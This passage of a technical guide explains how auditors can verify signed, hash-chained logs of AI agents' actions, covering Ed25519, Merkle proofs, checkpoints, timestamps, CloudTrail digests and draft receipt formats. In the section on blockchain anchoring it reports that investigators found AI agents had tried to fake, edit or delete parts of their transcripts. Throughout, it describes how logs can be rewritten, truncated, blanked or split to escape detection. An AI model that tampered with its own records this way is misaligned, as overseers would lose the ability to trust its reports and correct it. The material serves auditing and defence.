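Even when values are stored as strings, a verifier should not convert them until it has rebuilt the signed bytes, because conversion can change the bytes without changing the meaning. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of a parser that recognises `"055"` as a whole number and writes it back as `"55"`. The same parser turns the time `"2019-01-28T07:45:10Z"` into `"2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z"`.

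Unicode can encode some characters in two ways. The "é" in an approver's name can be one character, or an "e" followed by a combining accent, and the two look identical on the screen. Some software converts one form to the other when it stores text, which is called normalisation. RFC 8785 requires every component to preserve the original form, so a database that normalises names will make genuine signatures fail verification.

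**Key order** can depend on the sorting rule when field names contain characters outside the basic Latin set. RFC 8785 compares names as sequences of 16-bit units, the way JavaScript stores text. This puts a grinning-face emoji before the Hebrew letter dalet with a dagesh, whereas sorting by UTF-8 bytes reverses them. RFC 8785 notes that field names rarely contain such characters, so a program with the wrong sorting rule could work for years before it fails. It provides a sample object with seven field names that developers can use to test their sorting.

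Most of these mistakes make a genuine signature fail, so when a signature fails, the auditor should ask for the original bytes before accusing anyone of forgery. Rounding numbers is the dangerous exception, because it can hide a change.

### How Ed25519 verification works

*RFC 8032 EdDSA* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) specifies Ed25519, the signature scheme that Kong, TKeeper and Turnkey all use. Ed25519 works with points on an elliptic curve, where two points can be added to get a third. The notation [n]B means the sum of n copies of the point B. Computing [n]B is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work out a large n from the result.

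Everyone uses the same starting point B. Adding B to itself L times gives the zero point, where L is a prime number slightly larger than 2^252. The signer derives a secret number a from the private key and publishes A = [a]B as the public key. To sign a message M, the signer derives a new secret number n for that message and computes:

```
R = [n]B
k = SHA-512(R || A || M)
S = (n + k·a) mod L
```

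The signature is R followed by S, 64 bytes in all. The verifier has A, M and the signature, and does the following:

1. Split the signature into R and S. Reject it if R or A isn't a valid point, or if S is not below L.
2. Compute k = SHA-512(R || A || M), and read the result as a whole number.
3. Check that [S]B = R + [k]A.

A genuine signature passes because [S]B = [n + k·a]B = [n]B + [k]([a]B) = R + [k]A. In the refund export, M contains the head h_3. Changing h_3 changes k, so the old S no longer satisfies the equation. A forger can't compute a new S without the secret number a.

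The test that S is below L is easy to overlook. Since [L]B is zero, S + L satisfies the same equation as S, so without the test anyone could turn a valid signature into a second one on the same message. This wouldn't let them alter a record, but software that uses signatures to recognise duplicates could miss one.

#### Why two libraries can disagree

The equation in step 3 is the simpler of two that RFC 8032 allows. The main one multiplies both sides by 8:

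```
[8][S]B = [8]R + [8][k]A
```

Ordinary signatures satisfy both equations, but a dishonest signer can make one that satisfies only the main equation. The curve has 8 times L points, including a few that become zero when multiplied by 8. The signer picks a nonzero one of these, T, uses R = [n]B + T instead of R = [n]B, and computes k and S as usual. Then [S]B = R − T + [k]A, so the simpler equation fails. Multiplying by 8 removes T, so the main equation holds.

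RFC 8032 describes checking the simpler equation as "sufficient, but not required". Cinal and Sobolewski (2025), in *On cofactored verification of EdDSA signatures*, argue that the standards favour the multiplied equation and that many developers have misread them as offering a choice. They found that two widely used libraries, OpenSSL and Cloudflare's CIRCL, use the simpler equation for Ed25519 but the multiplied one for Ed448, a related scheme. They also published an Ed448 signature that both libraries accept and another library, wolfSSL, rejects.

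Chalkias, Garillot and Nikolaenko (2020), in *Taming the many EdDSAs*, ran edge cases through popular Ed25519 libraries and found that most did not follow the latest recommendations. Fixing this is awkward because a library that changes its behaviour may give different results from its earlier versions. The Go Authors (2021) wrote tests that keep their library's behaviour constant in these cases, even where it departs from the specification.

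An editor without the private key can't exploit the difference, because adding T to an existing R changes k. But the operator, who has the key, could give the auditor a log that her library accepts, knowing that an expert with a different library will reject it in court. The contract should therefore specify which equation to use. If the two equations give different results, the auditor should report that too, because a signer who follows the standard procedure never produces such a signature.

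### Kong Konnect's published procedure

Kong Konnect is a commercial service for managing APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Its audit logs record logins, permission checks and API requests. They are not specifically logs of AI agents, but Kong's *Verify audit log signatures* explains in detail how to check them. The reader downloads a JWKS file from Kong's server, takes the public key from the field `x`, and decodes it into bytes. The key's entry in that file also names the algorithm and the curve, so the reader doesn't need to take these from the log. The reader then removes the signature from a log entry, decodes it, and uses Ed25519 to check it against the rest of the entry.

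To recover the signed text from an entry in the Common Event Format (CEF), which puts each event on one line, the reader deletes the `sig` field, its value and the whitespace before it. In JSON, the reader deletes the field, its value and the comma before it, and must not change any other formatting, because Kong signs the original text and not a canonical form. Converting an entry between CEF and JSON changes the signed bytes, so the signature no longer verifies. Konnect now offers a third format, which wraps the JSON object in an outer `event` field. Kong's *Konnect and Dev Portal audit logs*, the current reference, doesn't specify whether the signature covers this wrapper.

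Kong's documentation contains an example of damaged bytes. The original JSON sample is a single line with the number 3895213347334635099 in the field `trace_id`. A later version of *Verify audit log signatures* shows the same event spread over many lines, and the number is now 3895213347334635000. A JavaScript program that reads the first number and writes it again produces the second. Kong doesn't explain the change, but a formatting tool probably caused it. If someone prepared an entry the way the later sample shows, a genuine signature would fail verification. The current reference lists `trace_id` as a string, which avoids the rounding.

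The `sig` field is present only if someone has configured signing. The current instructions say to decode the "private key", which must be a mistake for the public key. The reference lists no key identifier among an entry's fields, so after a rotation an auditor may have to try every key she has saved. Konnect also deletes its logs after seven days, which leaves little time to ask Kong for a second copy.

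Kong signs each entry separately, and none of the listed fields links an entry to the one before it, so the auditor can't carry out step 6 on such a log. A deleted entry leaves no trace in the others. Zhao points out more generally that a signature authenticates the entries supplied but doesn't show whether any are missing.

If the auditor is checking one of Kong's customers, she can get the key from Kong's server, because the customer keeps the logs on its own systems but can't change the key on Kong's. If she is checking Kong itself, she needs a copy of the key from before the dispute. Kong Gateway, which customers can run on their own machines, works differently. In Kong's guide to signing Gateway logs, the customer creates the key pair and copies the private key into the software that writes the log. The customer is then the signer, and the auditor can't use Kong's server to confirm the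 key. In the guide's validation step, the reader only checks that the entry contains a signature.

### Who supplies the verification program

If the operator runs the verification program, its result is just another status flag from the operator. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), which describes a vendor's own system, states, "The verifier must run somewhere we do not." It argues that any other arrangement relies on the party being checked. The paper also acknowledges that the operator controls the infrastructure that signs the records, even when the verifier is independent.

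Running the program on the auditor's computer is not enough if the operator wrote the program. A dishonest operator could include a second trusted key, or make the program print "valid" for every log from one customer. Even if the operator is honest, the program may share a bug with the software that wrote the log. For example, if both round large numbers the same way, neither will detect that a refund number has changed.

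One solution is to use general-purpose tools. Seyedkazemi Ardebili designed NovaFabric's bundles so that a reader can check the file hashes with the standard command `sha256sum`, the signatures with a separate open-source program, and the structure with any JSON Schema validator. A schema describes the fields that a file should contain. The bundle includes its own schemas, which keeps old bundles readable but means that whoever assembled the bundle also supplied the rules for checking its structure. If the operator left the approval field out of both the records and the schema, the structural check would still pass. The auditor should get the schema separately, as she does the key.

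*Janus* instead uses a verifier with a reproducible build, so anyone who compiles the source code in the prescribed way gets exactly the same bytes. An auditor can have someone read the source code, compile it, and confirm that the result matches the program she received. A match rules out hidden changes between the source code and the program, but not mistakes in the source code.

A programmer can write a separate verifier for the refund format in an afternoon if the format's specification is clear. The work requires a loop over the records, a canonical-form library and an Ed25519 library. If the specification is too unclear for an outsider to write a verifier, the auditor depends on the operator's program to interpret the log.

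The auditor should test whichever program she uses on files that ought to fail. RFC 8032 includes sample keys, messages and signatures. The program should accept each sample and reject it after she changes one character of the message. She should also run it on the refund export with r2 altered, once with the old hashes and once with new ones. These tests catch a program that accepts everything, but not one that gives wrong results only for a particular customer's logs. In an important dispute, she should therefore also run a second program, written by someone else, on the same export.

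## Partial exports, cut-off logs and rewritten histories

Even if the refund export passes every check, the auditor knows only that the holder of the operator's key signed the records in her file. The shop may have left out records to protect other customers, the log may stop before the payment, or the shop may have rewritten r2 before signing. The auditor needs more than a signature on the supplied records to address any of these problems.

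### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

An operator often can't hand over a whole log because it contains other people's data, but a hash chain makes it hard to hand over only part. To check r2 against the head h_3, the auditor needs h_1, r2 and the full text of every later record. If the log had a million records, the operator would have to disclose almost all of them.

The Merkle trees in Microsoft's toolkit and libro avoid this. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an exact definition. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, but its tree works for any records. With SHA-256 as the hash, it has two rules:

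```
leaf(r)    = SHA-256(0x00 || r)
node(x, y) = SHA-256(0x01 || x || y)
```

To find the root of n records, split the list after the first k, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. Find the root of each part in the same way, and combine the two roots with `node`. For the refund log, k is 2:

```
root = node(node(leaf(r1), leaf(r2)), leaf(r3))
```

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish records from nodes. Without them, a forger could join two neighbouring hashes, present the 64 bytes as a single record, and get the same root.

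If the shop signs the root along with the log's name and record count, it can prove that r2 is in the log without showing r1 or r3. It sends r2, r2's position, and an inclusion proof containing leaf(r1) and leaf(r3). The auditor computes leaf(r2), combines it with leaf(r1) on the left, combines that result with leaf(r3) on the right, and compares the final result with the signed root.

Each hash in the proof takes her up one level of the tree. A tree of a million records has 20 levels, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, so the proof needs at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, compares a hash chain with a tree for a log of 80 million events. Proving that the log contained a randomly chosen event might take 800 MB with a hash chain, whereas their tree-based prototype produced a 3 KB proof.

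The operator still chooses which records to prove. The shop could supply r1 and r3 with valid proofs and leave out r2, so the auditor sees only a request and a payment. If the signed count is three and she has positions 1 and 3, she knows another record exists and can ask for it. But in a partial export from a log of a million records, nearly every position is missing, and she can't tell which missing records matter.

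Crosby and Wallach propose a remedy called Merkle aggregation. Each node also contains a summary of the records below it, such as which refund numbers they concern, and the node's hash covers the summary. When the auditor asks for every record about refund 17, the operator has to open each branch whose summary includes that number, and the auditor can check that the operator skipped none. This works only if the software labelled the records correctly when it wrote them.

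### Hiding a value without breaking the hash

Sometimes the auditor needs the decision in r2 but isn't allowed to see the customer's name. The operator can write a hash of the name into the record and reveal the name later to someone entitled to see it. Cryptographers call this hash a commitment because the operator can't reveal a different name without finding a collision.

A plain hash hides only values that nobody can guess. There are a million possible refunds of up to 10,000 euros, counted in cents, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds to find the one that matches. A date of birth within the last century takes fewer than 37,000 guesses, and a field that contains either "approves" or "denies" takes two. The usual protection is to add a random string, called a salt:

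```
commitment = SHA-256(salt || value)
```

With a random salt of 128 bits, someone testing a guess would have to try it with up to 2^128 salts. The operator stores the salt with the value and reveals both together. Each value needs its own salt. Otherwise, equal values would have equal commitments, and revealing one would expose the others. The format should fix the salt's length. If it doesn't, the operator can move the boundary between salt and value and claim to have committed to something else.

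Inclusion proofs can leak values too. When the shop proves r1, it has to send leaf(r2) as the neighbouring hash. If the auditor can guess the rest of r2, she can hash one version with "approves" and one with "denies" and see which one matches leaf(r2). A random salt inside every record prevents this.

Hashing sensitive values is common in designs for agent logs. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a proxy that checks each tool call against a signed authorisation. Its log replaces sensitive arguments with hash commitments, so the operator can disclose the arguments later without keeping personal data in bulk. *halo-record*, a Python package that records agents' actions, also hashes arguments before recording them. In either case, hashes of amounts and account numbers give little privacy unless the operator salts them.

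#### Erasing content from a chained log

A privacy law may require an operator to delete a customer's messages, but deleting a row breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway of the same name that permits or refuses an agent's tool calls, logs every decision, and allows content to be deleted without breaking the chain. Each row's hash covers the decision and a hash of the content, but not the encrypted content itself, which sits in separate columns. After the retention period, a program clears those columns, marks the rows as redacted, and adds a record of the redaction to the chain.

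After the operator erases a call's content, the chain still passes its check, so an auditor can confirm that the gateway refused a certain call on a certain day. She can no longer confirm what the call contained unless someone else kept a copy whose hash she can compare with the one in the log. She should also check that the operator erased the content on schedule rather than shortly after a complaint.

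Kodathala writes that the erased payloads become unrecoverable. Whether they do depends on how the content hash, which remains in the log, was computed. If it is a plain SHA-256 hash, someone can still test guesses at a short message such as "yes, refund him" against it. Salting the hash and erasing the salt along with the message would prevent this.

#### Converting a log to another format

Companies often convert logs to a common format so that one program can search them all. The original signature then no longer verifies, as with Kong's logs. Canonical form can't fix this, because conversion usually renames some fields and drops others.

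Kodathala measured an extreme case of this with receipts stored as image files. A separate Ed25519 signature verified in all 25 trials on the untouched file, but never after JPEG compression, resizing, a screenshot or cropping. aiAuthZ prints an HMAC tag inside a QR code. The tag verified in 94% of trials on average across eight kinds of handling, but only someone with the key can check it.

A program that imports logs can hash or sign the converted records, but this protects them only from the moment of import. halo-record, which accepts logs from several other systems, labels each record with its source, so a reader can tell whether it captured the event itself. To preserve the protection from before the import, the operator has to keep the original bytes and signature with the converted record. The auditor can then verify the original and check the converted values she relies on against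 it.

### Logs that stop too early

If someone removes r3 from the refund log, the remaining records show a request and a refusal, as if the human review had worked. They also form a valid chain with the head h_2. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) acknowledge this problem in their audit log for a program that screens gene-editing plans drawn up by AI agents. Every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a verifier can't distinguish a cut-off log from a complete but shorter one. Their verifier therefore accepts a head and a record count that the auditor has kept elsewhere. The documentation of *arcaeon ledger*, another agent logging tool, warns that its chain also passes verification after someone removes the newest rows.

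The signature on the refund export covers the record count, so an editor who has only that file can't shorten it without invalidating the signature. But many operators sign a new head every hour or every night. If the shop signed the log after r2 and before r3, its signature over the count 2 and the head h_2 stays valid. An editor who has kept that earlier signature can attach it to the two-record version. The operator can also sign the shorter log.

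The auditor can make this harder by requiring a signed head dated after the period she is investigating. If she asks about April, an editor can't use a head from mid-April, and an operator that has hidden r3 has to sign a false statement about all of April. She should also keep the count and head of every export she receives. If a later export has fewer records, or its first three records no longer produce h_3, someone has cut or changed the log. For her first export, she has no earlier head to compare it with, so she needs one that somebody else kept.

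### Checkpoints held by another party

The operator can give a party it doesn't control a checkpoint, meaning the log's head and record count at a given moment. The auditor gets the checkpoint from that party and compares its head with the one she recomputes, as she would with a head from an independently run write-once store. If the log has grown since the checkpoint, she recomputes the chain up to the checkpoint's record count, compares the heads there, and then continues to the end.

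halo-record uses checkpoints in almost their simplest form. Its witness stores two numbers, the record count and the head, and never sees the records. The chain has no secret key or signature, so all its protection against a rewrite by the operator comes from the witness. The package can also write its checkpoints to a local file, but the operator could rewrite that file along with the log. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the package's author, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the project by running a hosted witness. If the operators pay for it, auditors will have to consider how independent it is.

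The halo-record documentation describes the witness as a way to prove completeness. It names two threats: an operator could delete a bad day's records and rebuild the chain, or never write a record at all. Checkpoints can expose the deletion if they covered the deleted records, but they can't expose an action that nobody recorded.

Ali and colleagues caution that, in their current release, the same administrator controls the log and the verifier, and could rewrite the log from any point without detection. The software can send the log's head to an outside store, but the release doesn't operate one. aiAuthZ provides the current head on request and leaves the operator to deposit it. An auditor who reads that a product "supports anchoring" should therefore ask where the log heads have been deposited.

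#### The window before a checkpoint

Checkpoints don't protect a record until the next deposit. If the reviewer refuses the refund at 10:05, the agent pays it at 10:40, and the shop deposits its log's head every hour on the hour, the shop has until 11:00 to change or remove any of the three records. If it makes its first deposit after the customer complains, it can rewrite every record from before the complaint.

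More frequent deposits shorten the window. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) suggests immediately depositing hashes of important events, such as human approvals and external tool calls, and leaving routine messages for periodic batches. This reduces the cost, but the operator decides which events count as important, so the contract should list them.

### What a timestamp proves

An operator can also have a timestamp authority sign its heads. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), known as RFC 3161, specifies the most widely used method. The operator sends a hash to the authority, which returns a signed statement containing the hash and the time. The statement proves that the data existed before that time, and anyone with the authority's public key can check it years later. If the shop rewrites r2 on 2 May, it can't get a timestamp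 dated 1 May for the new head. Adams notes that an organisation may run an authority for internal use, so the auditor has to find out who runs the one that signed the statement.

A timestamp doesn't prove that a log is the only version. On 1 May, the shop could prepare one log with "denies" and another with "approves", get timestamps for both, and later export whichever suits it. The authority signs any hash it receives and doesn't need to compare it with earlier ones. The shop would have to prepare the false version before it knew whether anyone would complain, which rules out most improvised cover-ups, though a program could prepare one for every refusal. If the operator stores the timestamps itself, it can also withhold the latest ones and present a cut-off log.

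Mandato chains its records by hash and periodically computes a Merkle root over a batch of them. Its basic version has each root timestamped under RFC 3161. Racioppi plans to move to qualified timestamps, which come from providers that meet the requirements of the EU's eIDAS regulation. These carry a legal presumption of integrity, so anyone who disputes one has to show that it is flawed.

Racioppi also argues that an auditor with the log, the checkpoints and the public keys can verify that the log is intact and complete without trusting the operator, because every tool call has to go through the proxy. But the operator runs the proxy and could get qualified timestamps for two versions of its log. Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could suppress records before a checkpoint, and suggests shorter checkpoint intervals and co-signing as remedies. Mandato is still under construction, and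 the paper has no test results.

#### Anchoring in a blockchain

Brömme proposes computing a Merkle root over a batch of agent records and anchoring it, which means putting it in a blockchain transaction. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend under shared rules, so no single party can rewrite it. An agent could still change its own log, but not a root that is already in the blockchain. Brömme is responding to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which, as Brömme recounts, investigators found that OpenAI's agents had tried to fake, edit or delete parts of their transcripts.

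The blockchain proves only that a record existed by the time the transaction became final. Brömme adds that the order of transactions can reflect fees, batching or network delays, so the log needs its own sequence numbers to show which event came first. The paper describes an architecture but doesn't test it.

Anyone can anchor any hash, so the shop could still anchor two versions of its log. But everyone can see the transactions on a public blockchain, so if the shop's contract specifies one account for anchoring, the auditor can look up every root that account has posted and ask for the log behind each. Public access also makes salting more important, because an unsalted hash of a guessable value would stay public for as long as the blockchain exists.

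### Consistency proofs

To catch an operator that keeps two versions of the log, someone has to check that each new checkpoint extends the previous one. With a hash chain, this check requires all the records in between. A halo-record witness doesn't have those records, so it can detect that the record count has fallen, but not that a new head comes from a different history.

Crosby and Wallach use a Merkle tree to detect rewritten histories. They assume that the logger, which builds and signs the log, is untrusted. For any two roots it has signed, it must prove that the later log contains the earlier one unchanged. Certificate Transparency, which uses almost the same tree, calls this a consistency proof. The proof is a list of hashes from which a verifier can compute both roots.

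Suppose the refund log grows from three records to seven. Under Laurie and colleagues' rules, the proof consists of four hashes:

```
A = node(leaf(r1), leaf(r2))
B = leaf(r3)
C = leaf(r4)
D = root of r5, r6 and r7
```

The verifier, who already has both roots, computes:

```
old root = node(A, B)
new root = node(node(A, node(B, C)), D)
```

The hash A covers r2 and appears in both lines. If the shop has changed r2, A differs between its old and new trees. Whichever version it sends, one of the two results will be wrong. The verifier doesn't need to see any records. A proof for a log of n records has at most ⌈log2 n⌉ + 1 hashes. For a million records, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

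A consistency proof is useful only if someone asks for it. Crosby and Wallach point out that whoever runs a logger can tamper undetected with any record or head they know nobody will audit. In their design, clients therefore pass each new head to auditors as soon as they receive it, and at least one auditor has to be honest.

### Split views and witnesses that co-sign

An operator can also create a split view by keeping two logs, one with "denies" for the regulator and one with "approves" for the auditor, and extending each consistently. Each reader's proofs will then pass. Laurie and colleagues concede that the operator of a Certificate Transparency log could do the same to users, who therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedies to other specifications.

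Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors compare the heads they received, for example through a gossip protocol, in which participants keep passing heads to one another. Alternatively, the logger can publish its heads where everyone sees the same ones. Once someone holds heads from both logs, the operator can't produce a consistency proof between them, and its signatures on the two heads are evidence against it.

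The auditor may act on a false log before heads are compared. Witnesses that co-sign heads can prevent this. Each witness stores the last head it signed for a log. The operator sends it the next head with a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the proof is valid. The auditor accepts a head only if at least t of n witnesses named in advance have signed it. She must obtain the witnesses' public keys outside the export.

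To create a split view, the operator needs t signatures on each of two conflicting heads. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2t − n of them must sign both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness may be enough. With a threshold of four, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but no new head can be accepted if two witnesses are offline.

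Co-signing witnesses don't read the records, so they can't tell whether r2 was true when the harness wrote it. They also can't stop an operator from starting another log under a new name. This is another reason for the auditor to get the log's name from the contract.

### CloudTrail's signed digest files

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has a service called CloudTrail that logs the requests a customer's users and programs make to AWS. These can include requests from an AI agent. AWS has offered signed hourly checkpoints for these logs for years, and the samples in its documentation date from 2015.

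AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how the checkpoints work. CloudTrail delivers log files to the customer's own storage and hashes each one. Every hour it also delivers a digest file, which lists the past hour's log files and their hashes. AWS signs the digest with a private key that the customer doesn't have. According to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, the signature covers the digest's end time, storage location and hash, as well as the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a chain.

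The agent's operator can edit the log files in its storage, but it can't sign a matching digest. An auditor has to wait for the hourly digest before she can check the files, but she can still detect changes made in the meantime, because the digest will contain the hash that AWS computed. She also has to trust AWS, which both writes and signs the log.

The schedule also helps auditors detect cut-off logs. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that CloudTrail delivers an empty digest even when nothing happened in an hour, so an auditor can distinguish a quiet hour from a missing digest. But the operator can turn the feature off. In AWS's example, a customer disables it from noon on 2 January to noon on 10 January, and the log files from those eight days never get a digest. The next digest starts a new chain, and its links to the previous digest are empty. If an auditor finds a digest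 like this in the middle of the period she is auditing, she should ask why the operator turned the feature off. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* notes that the first digests take about an hour to arrive after the operator turns it on.

A gap can also have an innocent cause. Wrong storage permissions or a service disruption can stop CloudTrail from delivering digests. CloudTrail tries again after the problem is fixed, and the digests may arrive out of order, so the chain can look broken for a while.

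#### Checking a copy outside AWS

CloudTrail's own command for checking logs needs a connection to AWS and works only on files in their original location. An auditor who receives copies on a disk has to write her own program or find someone else's. She should get the public keys directly from AWS before she goes offline. She also needs the latest digest's signature. AWS stores it in the digest file's metadata, not its contents, so an ordinary copy may not include it. Each digest contains the signature of the one before it, so without the metadata she can still check every digest except the last.

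If someone else runs AWS's command for her, she should read the whole output. In AWS's sample output, the last lines show that 22 of 23 digest files and 63 of 63 log files were valid. The command can't check log files listed in an invalid digest, and it apparently leaves them out of the second total. A reader who looked only at "63/63 log files valid" wouldn't know that an hour of logs had gone unverified. The command also ignores files that no digest lists, so it won't report a log file that someone has planted in the storage.

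### When the anchoring service is offline

An operator has to decide in advance what its agent should do when it can't deposit a checkpoint. If the agent keeps working, one deposit of the latest head after the service returns will cover every record since the previous checkpoint, but the operator could have rewritten those records during the outage. If the agent stops, a fault at another company stops the shop's refunds. The shop could compromise by letting the agent answer questions during an outage but holding back payments until a deposit succeeds.

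An operator could also pretend that the service was down. The auditor should ask the service for its own outage history, and treat records from any unexplained gap as unverifiable. Only some mechanisms let her check older records while the service is offline.

| Mechanism | Whom the auditor has to trust | What the operator can still rewrite | If the service is offline during the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
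| Witness that stores heads, as in halo-record | The witness, to keep the heads and not collude with the operator | Records since the last deposit | She can't compare heads unless she saved them earlier |
| RFC 3161 or qualified timestamp, as in Mandato | The authority's clock and key | Records since the last timestamp; it can also choose between versions timestamped earlier | She can check timestamps supplied with the export |
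| Co-signing witnesses | Enough of them that fewer than 2t − n are dishonest | Records since the last co-signed head | She can check signatures supplied with the export |
| Blockchain, as Brömme proposes | The network's rules, and the contract's statement of which account to check | Records not yet covered by a final transaction | She needs her own copy of the relevant part of the blockchain |
| CloudTrail digests | AWS | Log files delivered while the feature was off | She can check copies if she saved the keys and the last signature |

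## What published formats and rules require

Whether an auditor can run these checks depends partly on the log's format. During 2026, at least seven people submitted formats for agent records to the IETF as Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft. An individual draft has no standing as a standard, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. Two of the seven authors marked their drafts for the standards track, and another put the word "standard" in the format's name, but these labels reflect only the authors' hopes. Each draft has a single author, who lists a company affiliation, and several describe software that already uses their format.

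Two of the formats package a whole agent run. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) describes an archive file that contains a session's log and a program for checking it. *RER Run Artifact Format* (Cardillo, 2026) combines the log with a signed statement of what the agent was permitted to do, such as which tools it could call. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a chained log with twelve required fields in every record. The other four drafts define receipts, which are records that the writer signs one at a time. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) covers decisions to allow or refuse a tool call. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) and *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) cover the actions themselves. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adds a way to register receipts in an outside log.

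| Draft and revision | Signature | Who signs | Signed bytes | Where the verifier gets the key | Outside anchoring | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVS, Stone, -01, September 2026 | Optional | Holder of the session's identity key | A hash that depends on seven fields of each row | A file in the bundle | None specified | Pass, fail or skip |
| Acta Signed Receipts, Farley, -03, August 2026 | Compulsory | The issuer, typically a proxy between the agent and its tools | The payload in canonical form | A published key list or another source outside the receipt | Optional, in a public log | Accept or reject |
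| Agent Action Receipts, Sahu, -00, August 2026 | Compulsory | The program that enforces policy on the agent's machine | Up to seven fields in a fixed order | A copy in the receipt, which must match a trust anchor | Not required | Success, or failure at a stated line |
| Agent Audit Trail, Sharif, -01, August 2026 | Optional | The agent, or a separate recorder | A hash of the record without its signature | Not specified | Optional timestamps; outside storage of session hashes recommended | Pass or fail for each check |
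| RER artifact, Cardillo, -01, June 2026 | Compulsory | The software that runs the agent | A header with the log's head and a hash of the permissions | Outside the file, looked up by fingerprint | None specified | Pass or fail for each of seven checks, and overall |
| evidence.*, Msebenzi, -00, July 2026 | Compulsory | The operator | The record in canonical form, without its signature | A published key list; the record contains the key's fingerprint | Not required | Valid, invalid or unverifiable |
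| SCITT profile, Toraman, -01, August 2026 | Compulsory | The producer of the receipt | A hash of the receipt without its own hash and signature value | A set of trusted keys obtained elsewhere | Optional registration | Valid, malformed, tampered or untrusted, with further results for chains |

An auditor needs to know which revision a log follows, because the rules for signing and checking change between revisions. Until April 2026, Stone's format joined a row's fields with colons before hashing them, so two different rows could have the same hash. An early revision of Farley's draft gave two conflicting definitions of the signed bytes. Msebenzi found further contradictions in a later revision by writing an independent verifier for it. A verifier for Toraman's current revision rejects some receipts that a verifier for the previous revision might have accepted.

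### Who signs, and what the signature covers

None of the seven drafts requires a signature from anyone outside the operator's control, and Msebenzi explicitly states that the operator signs its own records. The operator can therefore still sign a false r2 in all seven formats.

Farley offers a partial remedy. A receipt can list the evidence behind a decision, and the supplier of each piece can sign it with their own key. If another company handled the review in the refund case and signed the refusal, the shop could leave the refusal out but couldn't turn it into an approval. Farley tells readers to count such evidence as independent only if they got the supplier's key from outside the receipt and know that the receipt's signer doesn't control it. The signed evidence doesn't identify the receipt it appears in, so the auditor also has to check that the evidence's reference concerns this refund.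 Otherwise the shop could reuse an approval from another refund.

In Sahu's format, the signature covers up to seven fields in a fixed order, while the link to the previous record is a hash of that record's exact line of text, including its signature and any extra fields. An auditor can therefore check the links without converting records to canonical form, but reformatting a single line breaks the chain. Extra fields in the last line are unprotected because the signature doesn't cover them and there is no later record to include them in a hash.

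Farley tells verifiers to use the algorithm named in the receipt, but taking the algorithm from the trusted key is safer. Farley lists only public-key schemes, so a forger can't pass off an HMAC tag as a signature, but the list is open to additions. Cardillo allows only Ed25519 and SHA-256, and any other algorithm would require a new version of the format.

### Optional signatures in Agent Audit Trail

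In Sharif's verification procedure, the verifier checks signatures "if signatures are present". Suppose the shop signed all three refund records. An editor could change r2 from "denied" to "success", delete all three signatures, and recompute the hashes that link the records. This would leave a well-formed unsigned log that passes every step of the procedure. The contract should state that the log is signed, so the auditor knows to treat a missing signature as a failure.

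In an unsigned log, each record contains the hash of the one before it, so no hash covers the last record, r3, until another record follows. If the export ends at r3, someone can change the payment's outcome to "failure" without recomputing any hashes. Sharif recommends ending each session with a closing record, which would protect r3, but no hash would cover the closing record itself.

Making signatures optional helps small operators start logging before they have a system for managing keys. Signing time is a weaker reason to make them optional. Sharif estimates that signing takes one to two milliseconds per record, while the call to the payment service in the draft's worked example, a £500 payment, takes 890 milliseconds. None of the six records in that example is signed.

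The draft is also unclear about whose key to use. For more demanding deployments, Sharif recommends that a component separate from the agent write the log and sign with its own key. But the verification procedure checks every signature with the agent's public key, so a verifier that follows it literally would reject those logs.

Sharif adds a useful rule about when the harness or gateway writes a record. A refusal must be in the log before the action it concerns, and in high-risk systems, every payment must have an earlier record of the decision to allow it. In the refund log, r2 would carry the label `pre_execution`. But the log's writer sets that label and could add it to a record made the next day. An outside timestamp obtained before the payment would be better evidence.

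### Blanking a record without the key

Two of the formats let an editor hide the refusal in r2 without the signing key. Sharif handles privacy requests by replacing the deleted record with a placeholder called a tombstone. The tombstone keeps the original's identifier, time and link to the previous record, and adds the original's hash. The next record links to that hash, so Sharif's validators accept the gap. But anyone can compute the hash, so an editor can replace r2 with a tombstone that cites a privacy request, and the signature on r3 remains valid. The tombstone also keeps r2's signature, which doesn't match the tombstone's contents, and Sharif doesn't specify how a verifier should treat that signature. The auditor should insist on a new signature for every tombstone.

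Cardillo's format lets the operator withhold an event's content, keep its hash, and set the field `payload_redacted` to true. Neither the signature nor any of the hashes it depends on covers that field. An editor can therefore delete the content of r2 and set the flag, and the file will still pass all seven checks. The auditor can see that someone has withheld the content but not who did it. Cardillo's optional bundle makes such an edit detectable, because its signature also covers a manifest that includes a hash of the whole file.

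### A verification script inside the bundle

An AIVS bundle contains the log, a manifest describing it, a signature file, the public key, and a Python script called `verify.py`. Stone calls this script the format's "core differentiator", because a recipient can run it without installing anything or going online. The script would also remain available if the company behind the format closed.

Anyone who can change the log can also change the verification script bundled with it. They could replace the script with one line that prints the success message from Stone's example, "VERIFIED: This session proof is intact and unmodified." An auditor can read the script before running it, but if she has to do that, she might as well use a verifier from another source. Stone recommends a separately distributed version for organisations that prohibit bundled scripts.

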